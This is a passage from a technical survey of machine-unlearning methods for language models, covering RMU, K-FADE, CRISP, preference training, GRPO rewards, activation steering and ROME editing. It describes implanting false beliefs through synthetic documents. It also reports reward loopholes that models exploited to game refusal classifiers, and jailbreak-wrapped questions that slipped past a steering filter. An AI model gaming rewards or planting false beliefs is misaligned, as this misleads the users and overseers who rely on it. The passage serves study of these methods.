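Most of the improvement in coherence comes from weakening the update as the answer becomes less likely, which NPO already did. Token selection adds almost nothing to fluency on either model, and TPO's fluency score on Llama-2-7B is slightly below NPO's. PALU's advantage is in forget quality and utility. Its utility was 0.62 on both models, compared with 0.59 and 0.60 for NPO.

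Zhai and colleagues conclude that suppressing the start of a sensitive span is enough to stop the model from producing the rest. That may hold for the sentence the model was trained to forget, but the replies about Hina Ameen are a reason to doubt that it holds for other sentences. One of their measures of forgetting is the share of the original answer's tokens that the model still predicts when given the original tokens before them. PALU brought this down to 59% on Llama-2-7B, below the retrained reference's 67%. A model could score just as well and still produce the name in a sentence that begins differently.

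## Scrambling the model's internal representations

Some methods act on the numbers inside the model instead of on its answer probabilities. The developer picks a point partway through the network and trains the model to produce meaningless numbers there whenever it reads text from the forget set. The model then usually produces degenerate output, but only on topics the forget set covers.

### Hidden activations and the RMU loss

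The hidden states, also called activations, start out as one vector per token. Each layer uses its weights and information from earlier tokens to add to these vectors, then passes only the updated vectors to the next layer. Zephyr-7B, an open chat model used in many of these experiments, has 32 layers and 4,096 numbers in each hidden state. After "Jorunn Vik was born in", the hidden states must contain the information later layers need to produce "Bergen".

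Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) corrupts these vectors. Li, Pan and colleagues published it together with the WMDP benchmark in 2024, and researchers still use it as a standard baseline. It works as follows:

1. Choose a layer fairly early in the network and keep a frozen copy of the original model.
2. Draw a random vector $u$ of length 1 and multiply it by a constant $c$. The product $cu$ stays fixed throughout training.
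3. On forget text, push the hidden state at the chosen layer towards $cu$.
4. On retain text, hold the hidden state at that layer where the frozen copy has it.

Write $h_\theta(x,t)$ for the hidden state at token $t$ of text $x$, and $h_0(x,t)$ for the frozen copy's. For a forget text $x_f$ and a retain text $x_r$, the loss is

$$\frac{1}{|x_f|}\sum_{t}\lVert h_\theta(x_f,t) - c\,u\rVert^2 \;+\; \frac{\alpha}{|x_r|}\sum_{t}\lVert h_\theta(x_r,t) - h_0(x_r,t)\rVert^2$$

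where $\alpha$ sets how strongly to protect the retain text. Training changes only weights in the chosen layer and just before it.

Unlike gradient ascent, RMU has a natural stopping point. The derivative of the forget term with respect to the hidden state is proportional to $h_\theta - cu$, so it shrinks toward zero as the hidden state approaches the target $cu$.

The later layers keep their old weights, which were trained to process the vectors that the early layers used to produce, and $cu$ is not one of those. Every token of the forget text also has the same target, so if training reached it exactly, the hidden states for "novelist", "born" and "in" would be identical, and the later layers would predict nearly the same next token at each position. Training gets only part of the way, but this probably helps explain why the output is so repetitive. On ordinary text, the later layers receive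 almost the same vectors as before, so they produce almost the same words.

### Nonsense on one subject

McKinney, Thudi and colleagues (2026), in *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era*, compared RMU on Zephyr-7B with their own method, K-FADE. They targeted biosecurity and cybersecurity knowledge, then gave the models 30,000 everyday instructions and looked for the replies that had changed most. Asked to summarize a passage about smallpox, the RMU model wrote fragments such as "fl fl fl pr" mixed with Greek letters, and for a passage on Ebola it produced mostly empty lines. The K-FADE model, asked how a virus enters a host cell, began "A virus (Ant Ant ) Ant" and continued that way. It also broke down when asked to compare two short DNA sequences.

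These are the worst cases out of 30,000, so they don't show how often the models fail. But the damage had spread to related knowledge, since the questions are harmless and a school biology course would cover some of them.

General tests barely showed that the models could no longer discuss viruses, because few of their questions cover the subject. K-FADE cut accuracy on the WMDP biosecurity questions from 64% to 30%, not far above guessing. Accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, fell only from 58.4% to 57.2%. On MT-Bench, where GPT-4 grades conversations out of ten, the score fell from 7.2 to 6.9. RMU's results were similar, at 30%, 57.5% and 6.7 on the same three tests.

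K-FADE's output resembles RMU's, but the method is quite different. It sets no target for the hidden states. Like gradient ascent, it raises a loss on the forget set's tokens, but it chooses each step so as to change the model's predictions on the retain set as little as possible. For a small change $\delta$ in the weights, the change in those predictions is approximately

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^\top G\,\delta$$

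This is a KL divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. The matrix $G$ measures how sensitive the retain predictions are to changes in each weight and each pair of weights. If $g$ is the gradient of the forget loss, the most efficient step is along $G^{-1}g$.

Suppose a model has two weights, both with a gradient of 1, and the retain predictions are 100 times as sensitive to weight A as to weight B. Plain gradient ascent moves both weights equally. K-FADE moves A only a hundredth as far as B. For the same rise in the forget loss, it disturbs the retain predictions about 25 times less. In a real model, $G$ would have one row per weight, so McKinney and colleagues approximate it layer by layer with pairs of much smaller matrices.

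For the WMDP experiment, K-FADE replaced the usual loss with $-z_c + \log\sum_{j\neq c}e^{z_j}$, where $z_c$ is the correct token's logit. The derivative with respect to $z_c$ is always $-1$, so the gradient on that logit is at full strength from the start and never shrinks. K-FADE limits the damage by taking only eight steps, scaled so that each changes the predictions on the retain data by roughly the same amount.

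K-FADE probably resembles RMU because of where it changes the model. It altered only layers 3 to 6, so, as with RMU, the later layers received vectors they had not learned to process. Neither loss specifies what the model should write instead. With both methods, brief further training restored most of the lost accuracy.

A single checkpoint can also mix fluent and broken replies. On TOFU, the K-FADE model had a forget quality of 0.87. It answered the question about the Karachi-born geology author with an invented name, "Adeel Ahmed", much as a retrained reference model would. But when asked which genre Hina Ameen writes in, it repeated "Hina" over and over.

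Other models return nothing. In *OBLIVIATE* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4o lists words that belong to the target, such as "Hogsmeade", and training pushes their output probabilities towards zero. Two more loss terms protect the rest of the model by matching its outputs to those of other models on related documents and encyclopedia text.

When Xu and colleagues left out those protective terms on the Harry Potter task, the model's general abilities collapsed. Fluency fell to 1.00, the lowest rating on GPT-4o's scale of 1 to 5, and MMLU accuracy fell to 27%. With both terms in place, the scores were 4.11 and 46%, about the same as before unlearning.

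The full method still gave blank replies to some prompts, including a sentence about how attackers get around two software defences and the start of a sentence about a TOFU author's book on leadership. A blank reply doesn't establish that the model has lost the information, so Xu and colleagues are too generous in interpreting the blanks as complete unlearning with a slight loss of fluency. The blanks also don't match the retrained reference, which finished the leadership sentence normally. With 10% of the TOFU authors in the forget set, the reference had a perplexity of 39 on the forget texts, while OBLIVIATE's was about $1.7 \times 10^{16}$.

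### The "Challenger" test

A model that breaks down on one subject must have some way of recognizing that subject. Peleg, Singh and colleagues (2026) found in *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* that a model trained with RMU can rely on a single word to do this.

The researchers made Llama-3.2-3B forget the Challenger disaster, the loss of a US space shuttle in 1986. All the forget questions named Challenger. The retain questions covered related subjects, such as other shuttles, without naming it. The researchers then asked ten harmless questions containing the word, for example about the Dodge Challenger car and the Challenger Deep, the deepest point in the ocean. The model was supposed to answer these as it had before unlearning, even where its original answer was wrong. They also repeated each question with a lower-case "challenger".

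The RMU model produced gibberish on all ten capitalized questions. When asked which carmaker produces the Challenger, it repeated "in the year", but when "challenger" was written with a lower-case "c", it correctly answered "Dodge". Its answers to the lower-case questions were all plausible, though often wrong.

Capitalized and lower-case spellings produce different tokens, which have different starting vectors. In this training data, the capitalized word perfectly separated forget text from retain text. The early layers could therefore satisfy both terms of the RMU loss by moving the hidden state towards $cu$ whenever that token appeared, without changing any of the model's knowledge about the disaster.

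If that is what happened, the model should still recall the facts when a question avoids the word, and it did. Peleg and colleagues tested 25 facts and counted one as known if the model gave it in response to any wording. Direct questions recovered 4% of the facts from the RMU model. Adding questions that identified the disaster indirectly, such as by its date, raised this to 80%. Questions that stated a detail and asked which event or shuttle it belonged to recovered all 25.

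| Method | Replies to the ten capitalized questions | Facts recovered by direct questions | Facts recovered by any question |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | Gibberish on all ten | 4% | 100% |
| Gradient difference | Mostly repetitive or incoherent | 0% | 16% |
| JensUn | "No" intruded in six | 0% | 12% |
| NPO | Rarely gibberish; two brought in the disaster | 16% | 96% |
| PDU | All fluent | 12% | 92% |
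| JensUn++ | All fluent | 0% | 4% |

JensUn trains the model to answer forget questions with "No idea" and to keep its original predictions on retain questions. It measures the distance to each target with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares two distributions with their average and, unlike the loss in gradient ascent, is bounded. The model often wrote "NoNoNo" instead of "No idea". It also did so on six of the harmless questions and two of the lower-case ones.

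JensUn++, which Peleg and colleagues designed as its successor, uses a full sentence of refusal and gives half the weight to the first token. In half of the training examples, the model sees the beginning of the original answer and has to switch to the refusal. In a separate run without these partial answers, questioning the model recovered 48% of the facts, compared with none for the complete method.

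PDU, which treats unlearning as a constrained optimization problem, did equally well on the harmless questions, but it removed very little of the targeted knowledge. NPO had the same weakness. A method can easily preserve fluent answers about cars if it leaves almost all of the model's knowledge of the shuttle intact.

JensUn++ was clearly the best of the six, but it also made the model forget too much. The model refused to say when the shuttle Challenger first flew. Its refusals were triggered by the shuttle as a topic, not by the word "Challenger" alone. Accuracy on questions about the shuttle apart from the disaster fell from 44% to zero. Training on a richer set of questions, including some about the shuttle's earlier history, brought it back to 36%.

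Even with the richer data, RMU left every fact recoverable by at least one question. Stronger training also damaged the model's general abilities. At the highest learning rate the researchers tried, MMLU accuracy dropped to 23.5%, no better than guessing, but they could still recover 76% of the facts by questioning the model.

Ten questions to one small model can't show how often RMU's scrambling depends on a particular word. But the gap between capital and lower-case letters is hard to explain otherwise, and the answers to the indirect questions also suggest this dependence.

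### Is gibberish on a hazardous topic a fault?

Peleg and colleagues consider gibberish and harmful made-up answers unacceptable on ethical and legal grounds, and want a clear refusal instead. Their main comparison, which left out RMU, had Llama-3.2-3B unlearn four topics in turn. The share of replies to questions about those topics that were gibberish was then 84% for gradient difference, 80% for PDU, 77% for JensUn, 25% for NPO and zero for JensUn++. Another language model judged the replies and disagreed with human raters in only 4 of 278 cases. MMLU accuracy stayed within a percentage point of the original for all five methods, so the breakdown was again largely confined to the unlearned topics.

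*BLADE* makes the opposing case that gibberish at least misleads nobody. This argument is strongest for requests for help with a weapon, since the developer doesn't owe that user a well-written answer. The fluent errors in these experiments lend it some support. When the NPO model was asked who makes the Dodge Challenger, it answered Chevrolet and then Pontiac, and some models generated false, damaging claims about a living celebrity.

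The defence works only if the gibberish stays within the hazardous material, and so far it hasn't. A student who asks how viruses enter cells gets the same gibberish as someone planning an attack. Replacing it with "I don't know", as *BLADE* proposes, would still leave the student without an answer. McKinney and colleagues themselves list the loss of fluency on forget topics as a limitation of K-FADE, because it shows that the model does not yet match a retrained one.

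### Fluent erasure: ELM and CRISP

In *Erasing Conceptual Knowledge from Language Models*, Gandikota, Feucht and colleagues (2024) argue that unlearning should remove a concept, preserve the model's other abilities, and leave the model able to write coherently when asked about that concept. Their method, Erasure of Language Memory (ELM), identifies which words belong to the concept by comparing the model's predictions under a prompt that invokes it with those under a harmless alternative. It then trains the model towards the harmless predictions, with a separate loss term that rewards fluent text on the erased subject.

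CRISP, from Ashuach, Arad and colleagues (2025), in *CRISP*, stays closer to RMU but changes much less of the hidden state. It relies on a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites a hidden state $h$ as a combination of many features, of which only a few are active at a time:

$$a = \sigma(W_{\mathrm{enc}}h + b_{\mathrm{enc}}), \qquad \hat{h} = W_{\mathrm{dec}}\,a + b_{\mathrm{dec}}$$

The numbers in $a$ give the strength of each feature, $\sigma$ sets most of them to zero, and $\hat{h}$ is the reconstruction of $h$. People can often interpret the features. For example, one feature in Llama-3.1-8B responds to text about viral infections in mammals.

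CRISP selects the features that are active on many more tokens in the forget set than in the retain set, and keeps those whose total activation is also much higher on the forget set. It then trains the model to lower the activation of those features on forget text while keeping its hidden states on retain text close to the original. A third loss term also keeps the hidden states close to the original on 20 harmless sentences about the target field, to protect fluency. CRISP is meant to reduce only the parts of the vector that carry the hazardous subject, whereas RMU replaces the whole vector.

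Ashuach and colleagues compared the three methods on two WMDP subjects. They gave each model 100 sentence openings from the target field, including harmless ones, and had Claude Sonnet 4 rate the fluency of the continuations from 0 to 2.

| Subject and model | Original | RMU | ELM | CRISP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity, Llama-3.1-8B | 1.24 | 0.56 | 0.25 | 0.77 |
| Biosecurity, Gemma-2-2B | 1.07 | 0.76 | 0.14 | 0.92 |
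| Cybersecurity, Llama-3.1-8B | 1.27 | 0.68 | 0.99 | 1.14 |
| Cybersecurity, Gemma-2-2B | 1.05 | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.81 |

CRISP produced the most fluent text in all four settings, though always less fluent than the original model's. It also preserved adjacent knowledge well. Llama's accuracy on ordinary biology questions fell from 77% to 74% with CRISP, 68% with RMU and 62% with ELM. Given the opening "Viral replication requires host cells", the CRISP model generated a sensible continuation about viral proteins. The RMU model produced a jumble of "is", "in" and "being", and the ELM model produced "blah blah blah" and a statement that it would talk about something else.

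ELM's scores on biosecurity are surprisingly poor for a method that trains for fluency. The choice of settings may partly explain this. Ashuach and colleagues tried 200 configurations of each method and picked the best by forgetting, retained knowledge and MMLU, without considering fluency. McKinney and colleagues instead used the Zephyr model released by ELM's developers, which scored slightly higher than RMU on MT-Bench, at 6.9 against 6.7. MT-Bench covers general conversation, so this result doesn't contradict the low scores on biosecurity. ELM also had side effects, such as offering a fun fact about black holes when asked to find the entry point of a short C program.

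The evaluation may also have favoured CRISP, because Claude Sonnet 4 wrote the 20 sentences that CRISP trained on, helped construct the test prompts and graded the replies. CRISP lost its lead when the target was Harry Potter, scoring 0.64 for fluency on Llama against RMU's 0.82. The case for suppressing selected features is still good, because CRISP made models forget roughly as much about biosecurity as RMU did, with less damage to the rest of their biology knowledge. Ashuach and colleagues acknowledge that some hazardous knowledge may remain in the model, and they leave testing its resistance to deliberate extraction for future work.

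## Training the model to give a different answer

A developer can choose a new reply and train the model to give it, whereas gradient ascent and RMU don't specify what the model should write in place of the old answer. For Jorunn Vik, the new reply might be "I don't know", a false birthplace such as Aarhus, or a few sentences about Norwegian fiction in general. The model then usually writes normal sentences, and the more common failure is that it retains the fact.

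### Why the text stays fluent and the fact can survive

Fine-tuning on a new reply is ordinary training, so the gradient from each target token shrinks as the model learns the reply. The target is also a well-formed sentence, so training raises the probability of the structural tokens that gradient ascent penalizes.

The model can retain the old answer after this training. Suppose the developer trains it on "Jorunn Vik was born in Aarhus". Each training step lowers a competing token's logit in proportion to that token's probability, so the push against "Bergen" starts at 0.97 and weakens as that probability falls. Once "Aarhus" has a probability of 0.99, all other tokens together have only 0.01. If "Bergen" has 0.009 of that and "Oslo" has 0.0001, the loss is close to zero, yet the model still ranks Bergen far above every other city except Aarhus.

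Training on a refusal may affect the old association even less. The model learns to begin its reply with "I" instead of "Jorunn". The training replies never contain the words "Jorunn Vik was born in", so the loss doesn't directly lower the probability of "Bergen" after those words. Any reduction comes from changes to shared weights. This is why JensUn++ also trains the model to switch to a refusal partway through the old answer.

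### Preference training

NPO derives from direct preference optimization (DPO), the standard method of preference training, but drops the preferred reply. DPO keeps it, and for unlearning the preferred reply is the new answer. Let $p_n$ and $p_o$ be the current probabilities of the new and old answers, and $q_n$ and $q_o$ their probabilities under the frozen copy of the original model. The loss is

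$$-\log \sigma(\beta m), \qquad m = \log\frac{p_n}{q_n} - \log\frac{p_o}{q_o}$$

The gradient contains the factor $\sigma(-\beta m)$, which starts at 0.5 and shrinks as $m$ grows. Suppose the frozen copy gives a particular refusal a probability of $e^{-40}$, and training raises this almost to 1. That alone adds 40 to $m$, and with $\beta = 0.1$ it cuts the factor to about 0.018. The old answer must become less likely, because the probabilities of all replies sum to 1, but the whole drop can come from its first word. "Bergen" may then be as likely as before once a reply has begun "Jorunn Vik was born in".

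*Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* (Turani, Parraga et al., 2026) tested DPO on TOFU with three Llama models. Its forgetting score is based on the probabilities that a model gives to the original answers and to paraphrases of them. With 1% of TOFU's fictional authors in the forget set, DPO scored between 0.02 and 0.22, compared with about 0.62 for the retrained references. The DPO models replied fluently but had forgotten very little.

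When the model was trained to forget 5% of the authors, the forgetting score rose to around 0.4, but utility fell from 0.60 to 0.05 on the smallest model. A gibberish classifier still rated the replies to questions about those authors as clean. This would happen if the model had learned to refuse questions about every author, which is a risk whenever the preferred reply is a refusal.

The model can also lose fluency. When Turani and colleagues split the same forget set into ten successive requests, the 3-billion-weight model's score for clean text fell from 0.92 after six requests to 0.29 after eight.

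### "Who's Harry Potter?" and its side effects

*Who's Harry Potter?* (2023), by Ronen Eldan and Mark Russinovich, is an early and influential example of training on substitutes. They wanted a Llama-2-7B model to continue passages from the Harry Potter novels as if it had never read them. To find replacement words, they trained a second copy of the model further on the books and noted which words became more likely. They also replaced names and invented terms with ordinary ones. They then fine-tuned the original model to predict the resulting generic words.

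Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026), in *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*, looked for unintended changes in this model. Their procedure has four steps:

1. Give the original and the changed model the same prompts, grouped by subject.
2. Show 20 pairs of replies from one group to another language model, which proposes a difference between the two.
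3. Ask a judge model to use that description to tell which of the two models wrote other replies, without seeing their labels.
4. Keep the description only if the judge does better than chance, after correcting for the number of descriptions tested.

None of the 135 proposed differences passed on prompts about personality and values. On average, fewer than one in 15 passed on questions about common misconceptions. But about 10 out of 50 passed on BOLD, a collection of text openings that often concern named people and things. The unlearned model more often left blanks or placeholders, listed options or repeated the prompt. It also made more factual errors, such as giving someone the wrong role, and tended to write vague or invented accounts where the original gave concrete details.

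These effects were mild. The judge's best score on any confirmed difference was 0.644, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Pope and colleagues found far more differences after training a different Llama model on another system's reasoning, with 108 of 135 differences in personality and values confirmed. Still, the blanks and errors suggest that training on fluent substitutes can slightly damage replies outside the forget set. The procedure compares typical replies, so it could easily miss a rare breakdown, and it doesn't test whether the model still knows the novels.

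### Training on documents from a false world

Training a model on one question and one new answer may change its response only to that wording of the question. Synthetic document fine-tuning (SDF) is meant to change the response wherever the fact comes up. A language model writes thousands of news articles, textbook passages and other documents that treat a false claim as true, and the developer trains the target model on them as if they were ordinary text.

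Wang, Griffin and colleagues (2025), in *Modifying LLM Beliefs with Synthetic Document Finetuning*, used SDF to implant false claims, including some about baking cakes. They count a model as believing a claim if it consistently behaves as though the claim were true. By that measure, the models came to believe all but the most implausible claims. They also tried using SDF for unlearning by training models on incorrect information about hazardous topics. The models then almost always gave that information, even in response to jailbreaks.

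Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, tested much more thoroughly how robust such claims are. They implanted 24 false facts, one at a time, in Llama 3.3 70B. For each fact, they wrote a detailed description of a world in which it was true, generated 40,000 documents from that description, and mixed them with 40,000 ordinary web pages. The web pages and a tag at the start of each synthetic document kept the model from bringing up the claim in unrelated conversations.

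The researchers then pressured the model in several ways. They told it that its training had included something false and to reason from first principles. They asked it to find the error in a passage based on the false claim. They also had Claude 4 Sonnet argue against the claim over four turns. Separately, they tested whether the model applied the claim without prompting, for example when it wrote code for a smart oven.

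The results depended on how plausible the claim was. The table's last column is about probes, simple classifiers that Slocum and colleagues trained on a smaller model's hidden states to separate true statements from implanted false ones.

| Kind of claim | Example | Under questioning | Could a probe detect it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event after the model's training data ends | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 | Usually held | No |
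| Earlier event that could have happened | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to the LIV tour in 2022 | Usually held | In 2 of 5 cases |
| Technical falsehood | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane | Usually held | Usually |
| Obvious falsehood | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Often failed | Yes |

The model used the inverse cube law of gravity to solve physics problems, but it recognized the law as false when asked to criticize a text that stated it. The model evidently still retained the correct law.

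A model can also stick to the new claim while still stating the original fact. Slocum and colleagues trained Qwen3-32B, a model that writes out its reasoning, to accept that cakes bake best at 450°F instead of 350°F. In one example, the model noted that 350°F was common advice and then settled on 450°F anyway. This succeeds as a test of belief in the new claim but fails as unlearning, because the model stated the fact it was meant to lose. A model trained on false documents about Vik could similarly write that some sources give her birthplace as Bergen but that she was really born in Aarhus.

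The probes don't establish whether the model retains its original knowledge. A probe that separates an implanted claim from true ones may have detected a trace of that knowledge, or only the style of the documents, which contained more expressions of surprise than ordinary web text. The claims the probes missed were mostly about recent events, on which the model had little or no earlier knowledge to overwrite. Slocum and colleagues say they studied how deeply models hold the new claim, not whether an attacker could extract the old one.

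*How can you tell if you've instilled a false belief in your LLM?*, a partial replication of the work by Wang and colleagues, argues that language models have a collection of belief-like tendencies instead of clear-cut beliefs that anyone can check. The gravity model's behaviour fits that description well. How firmly a model holds a false claim also depends on the training method. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) describes a model trained to accept whatever claims appeared in a marked part of its prompt. It did so better than a model without this training that was given the same claims, but it gave way under repeated challenge more readily than models trained by full SDF.

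Even if SDF succeeded completely, the model would not match the retrained reference. A model that had never read about Vik would spread its guesses over several cities, while the SDF model would name Aarhus almost every time. It would also give that false answer to people with an honest reason to ask. SDF makes more sense for weapons knowledge, where wrong answers help prevent misuse.

### Rewarding the desired behaviour

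Reinforcement learning doesn't require a fixed new reply. The model writes its own replies, and a reward function scores them. In group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the model answers each question several times, and each reply $i$ gets an advantage that compares its reward $r_i$ with the rest of the group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r)}{\mathrm{std}(r) + \epsilon}$$

Here $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Training makes replies with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. If every reply gets the same reward, all the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from that question.

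Balbastre, Orduña and Pérez (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Reward Specification and Benchmark Reliability*, used GRPO to make Qwen2.5 models forget ten people from RWKU, including Bruce Lee and Karl Marx. The models had between 0.5 and 7 billion weights. The ideal reply to a question about Lee's fighting style would discuss martial arts usefully without revealing anything specific to Lee. The researchers compared four rewards:

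- The word-list reward is 1 if the reply contains no forbidden word and 0 otherwise.
- The anti-refusal reward also requires the absence of forbidden words, but pays more when a classifier finds that the reply isn't a refusal.
- The rubric reward comes from a language model, which gives full marks for useful information on the wider topic that reveals nothing about the person. Refusals get zero.
- The refusal reward is the classifier's estimate of the probability that the reply is a refusal.

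The larger models initially answered nearly every question with facts about the person, so there was seldom a better reply to reward. None of the 7-billion-parameter models learned from the rubric reward when training started from the original model. Balbastre and colleagues therefore began by briefly fine-tuning the models on example answers about the wider topic. After that, all four rewards worked as training signals at every model size.

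They then asked each model 60 new questions about its target, and another language model labelled the replies. The table gives the medians over the ten people for the 7-billion-weight model. A reply can have more than one label, and the refusal label also covers avoiding the topic, so a useful answer about martial arts in general can count as both useful and a refusal. The last column shows the change in RWKU's own forget score, where a larger drop should mean more forgetting.

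| Reward | Useful on the wider topic | Reveals facts about the person | Refuses or avoids the topic | Change in RWKU forget score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word list | 96% | 50% | 18% | −0.16 |
| Anti-refusal | 98% | 37% | 46% | −0.19 |
| Rubric | 98% | 2% | 78% | −0.14 |
| Refusal | 9% | 7% | 95% | −0.04 |

Each reward also had loopholes. With the word list, the 7-billion-weight model could avoid the forbidden words and still reveal the facts, while the two smallest models refused or avoided almost every question. One model with the anti-refusal reward answered a question about Marx with several paragraphs about its programming and a supposed internet security edict, which the classifier didn't count as a refusal. When asked about Marlon Brando's acting technique, a model trained to refuse wrote only "This method is transformative", and the classifier counted that as a refusal.

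The rubric gave the best results, though a reply with full marks could still be poor. For example, a full-mark reply about Bruce Lee's martial art was a generic essay with doubtful details about karate films.

RWKU's forget score ranks these models very differently from the labelled replies. The anti-refusal model had the largest drop in score, although it revealed facts in more than a third of its replies. The rubric model revealed almost nothing but had only the third-largest drop. The refusal model refused or avoided nearly everything, but its score hardly changed.

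Balbastre and colleagues conclude that you can't tell from the benchmark score what a model has learned to do. They are right, but the disagreement between the score and the labelled replies may also mean that the replies are misleading. The new questions resembled those used in training, whereas RWKU asks for facts in other formats, including adversarial ones. A model that had learned to refuse only questions like those in training would produce exactly the refusal model's results. The rubric model's 2% may therefore understate how much it retains. The researchers also took only the most likely reply to each question, so they didn't measure what repeated sampling would reveal.

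The study provides little evidence about degenerate output because its labels had no category for it. The closest label, for drifting out of English, had a median of zero throughout. RWKU's entropy-based fluency score was 5.6 for the refusal model and between 6.9 and 7.2 for the other three, but short stock replies could explain the lower score. The study also had no label for false answers.

### Steering the answer without training

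Turani and colleagues' method, GUARD-IT, changes the model's answer while it is running, without changing its weights. The developer first clusters the forget texts by subject and records each cluster's average hidden state at one early layer. The average for the retain set, $\bar h_r$, serves as a reference.

When a question arrives, a small separate model compares it with the clusters. If nothing is similar enough, the language model answers as usual. Otherwise GUARD-IT averages the vectors of the matching clusters to get $p$ and removes the part that points in the same direction as the retain average:

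$$v = p - \frac{p \cdot \bar h_r}{\lVert \bar h_r \rVert^2}\,\bar h_r$$

It rescales $v$ to the typical length of a hidden state, giving $\hat v$, and subtracts a fraction $\alpha$ of it from the current hidden state $h$. Finally it restores the original length:

$$h' = (h - \alpha \hat v)\,\frac{\lVert h \rVert}{\lVert h - \alpha \hat v \rVert}$$

The hidden state therefore changes direction but not size. A small change in direction leaves the later layers much more usable information than RMU's random target does, which probably explains why the output stays coherent.

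On the 1% and 5% splits of TOFU, GUARD-IT kept utility within 0.01 of the original Llama models and scored between 0.80 and 0.84 for clean text. Its forgetting scores ranged from 0.53 to 0.68. Stronger steering made the text less clean. When Turani and colleagues removed the clusters and steered every input, utility on the smallest model fell to zero and the clean-text score fell to 0.40 or lower, which amounts to general collapse.

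The sample replies are all fluent, but one contains the targeted fact. The question was how the parents' jobs had influenced Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti, a TOFU author whose father was a florist and whose mother was a game developer. The smallest model wrote only that the parents' work had shaped the author's worldview. The 3-billion-weight model gave the father's job as chef and the mother's as florist. The largest model, with 8 billion weights, gave both jobs correctly. Its forgetting score on that split was 0.54, not far below the retrained reference's 0.61, so readers can't tell from the average that the model retained this fact.

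Turani and colleagues also tested using the same question filter to trigger an instruction to refuse. On the smallest model, the forgetting score was only 0.13, compared with 0.68 for steering. They take this as evidence that a refusal does not lower the probability of the old answer. That is plausible, but the replies also had a ROUGE score of 0.80 against the original answers. Real refusals would be unlikely to score that high, so the model may often have ignored the instruction.

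Steering can also suppress too much knowledge. On the news half of MUSE, GUARD-IT scored 0.7 for knowledge of the forgotten articles, while the reference model retrained without them scored 33.1. The steered model failed on many questions that the reference could evidently answer from other sources.

In a test on the smallest model, the filter recognized 86% of ordinary forget questions and 74% of those wrapped in jailbreak prompts. It missed the rest, which went to the original model with its knowledge intact. GUARD-IT therefore suppresses facts rather than removing them, as Turani and colleagues acknowledge. They intend it for models that a company runs on its own servers, since anyone who has the weights can leave out the steering.

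## Locating a fact in the weights and overwriting it

Model editing is more targeted than any of the training methods, because the developer calculates a small change to selected weights and adds it directly. Researchers invented editing methods, or editors, to correct outdated facts. Developers can also use them for unlearning, by replacing a fact with a refusal, a false answer or nothing.

An explicit formula determines the weight change, so both failures are easier to trace than after training. A single badly scaled edit can destroy a model's ability to produce coherent text. Even if the edit is well scaled and the model stays fluent, it may change only one of the ways the model can retrieve the fact.

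### A layer as a store of keys and values

Each layer of a language model has two parts. The attention part brings in information from earlier tokens, and the feed-forward part then processes each token's vector on its own, using two matrices:

$$k = \sigma(W_{\mathrm{in}}\,x), \qquad v = W k$$

Here $x$ is the token's hidden state after attention, $\sigma$ is a simple nonlinear function, and the layer adds the result $v$ to the hidden state. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) treats the second matrix, $W$, as a memory in which the vector $k$ is a key that identifies a subject and $v$ is the value that $W$ returns for it. At the last token of "Jorunn Vik", the value would include whatever the later layers need to produce "Bergen".

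A single matrix can hold many such pairs. If the keys all have length 1 and are perpendicular to each other, the matrix

$$W = v_1k_1^\top + v_2k_2^\top + v_3k_3^\top + \dots$$

returns exactly $v_1$ when multiplied by $k_1$, because every other term contains a product like $k_2^\top k_1$, which is zero. But a key with a few thousand numbers leaves room for only a few thousand perpendicular directions, and a model knows far more facts than that. Real keys must overlap, so changing the matrix's response to one key also changes its response to others. Most of what goes wrong in model editing comes from this overlap.

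### ROME, step by step

Meng and colleagues introduced rank-one model editing (ROME) in the same paper. ROME is now old and edits only one fact at a time, but later editing methods reuse most of its steps.

1. **Locate a layer.** The researchers ran the model on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown" and recorded every hidden state. They ran it again with random noise added to the subject's starting vectors, which usually made it lose the answer, "Seattle". Then they repeated the noisy run many times, each time restoring one hidden state to its recorded value, and measured how much of the answer's probability came back.
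2. **Compute the subject's key.** They fed the model 50 short random texts, each followed by the subject's name, and averaged the keys at the last token of the name. The average, $k_*$, should depend on the subject and not on the words before it.
3. **Find a value that yields the new answer.** With the weights frozen, they replaced the layer's output at that token with an adjustable vector, and used gradient descent to find the vector, $v_*$, that made the model predict the new answer. A penalty kept the model's continuation of "[subject] is a" close to the original, so Vik would still be a novelist.
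4. **Write the pair into the matrix.** The new matrix is

$$\hat W = W + \frac{(v_* - Wk_*)\,(C^{-1}k_*)^\top}{(C^{-1}k_*)^\top k_*}$$

The term $v_* - Wk_*$ is the gap between the value the developer wants and the one the layer currently returns. The matrix $C = KK^\top$ summarizes the keys that arise in ordinary Wikipedia text, and $C^{-1}$ makes the change smaller in the directions most common among those keys. The denominator is a single number that scales the change so that multiplying $\hat W$ by $k_*$ gives exactly $v_*$. The change is called "rank-one" because it is one column vector times one row vector.

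The tracing experiment covered 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion weights. Noise lowered the probability of the correct answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring a single hidden state, at the subject's last token in layer 15, recovered 8.7 of those points. The feed-forward part at that token accounted for up to 6.6 points and the attention part for 1.6, so the researchers concluded that the middle feed-forward layers recall facts about a subject.

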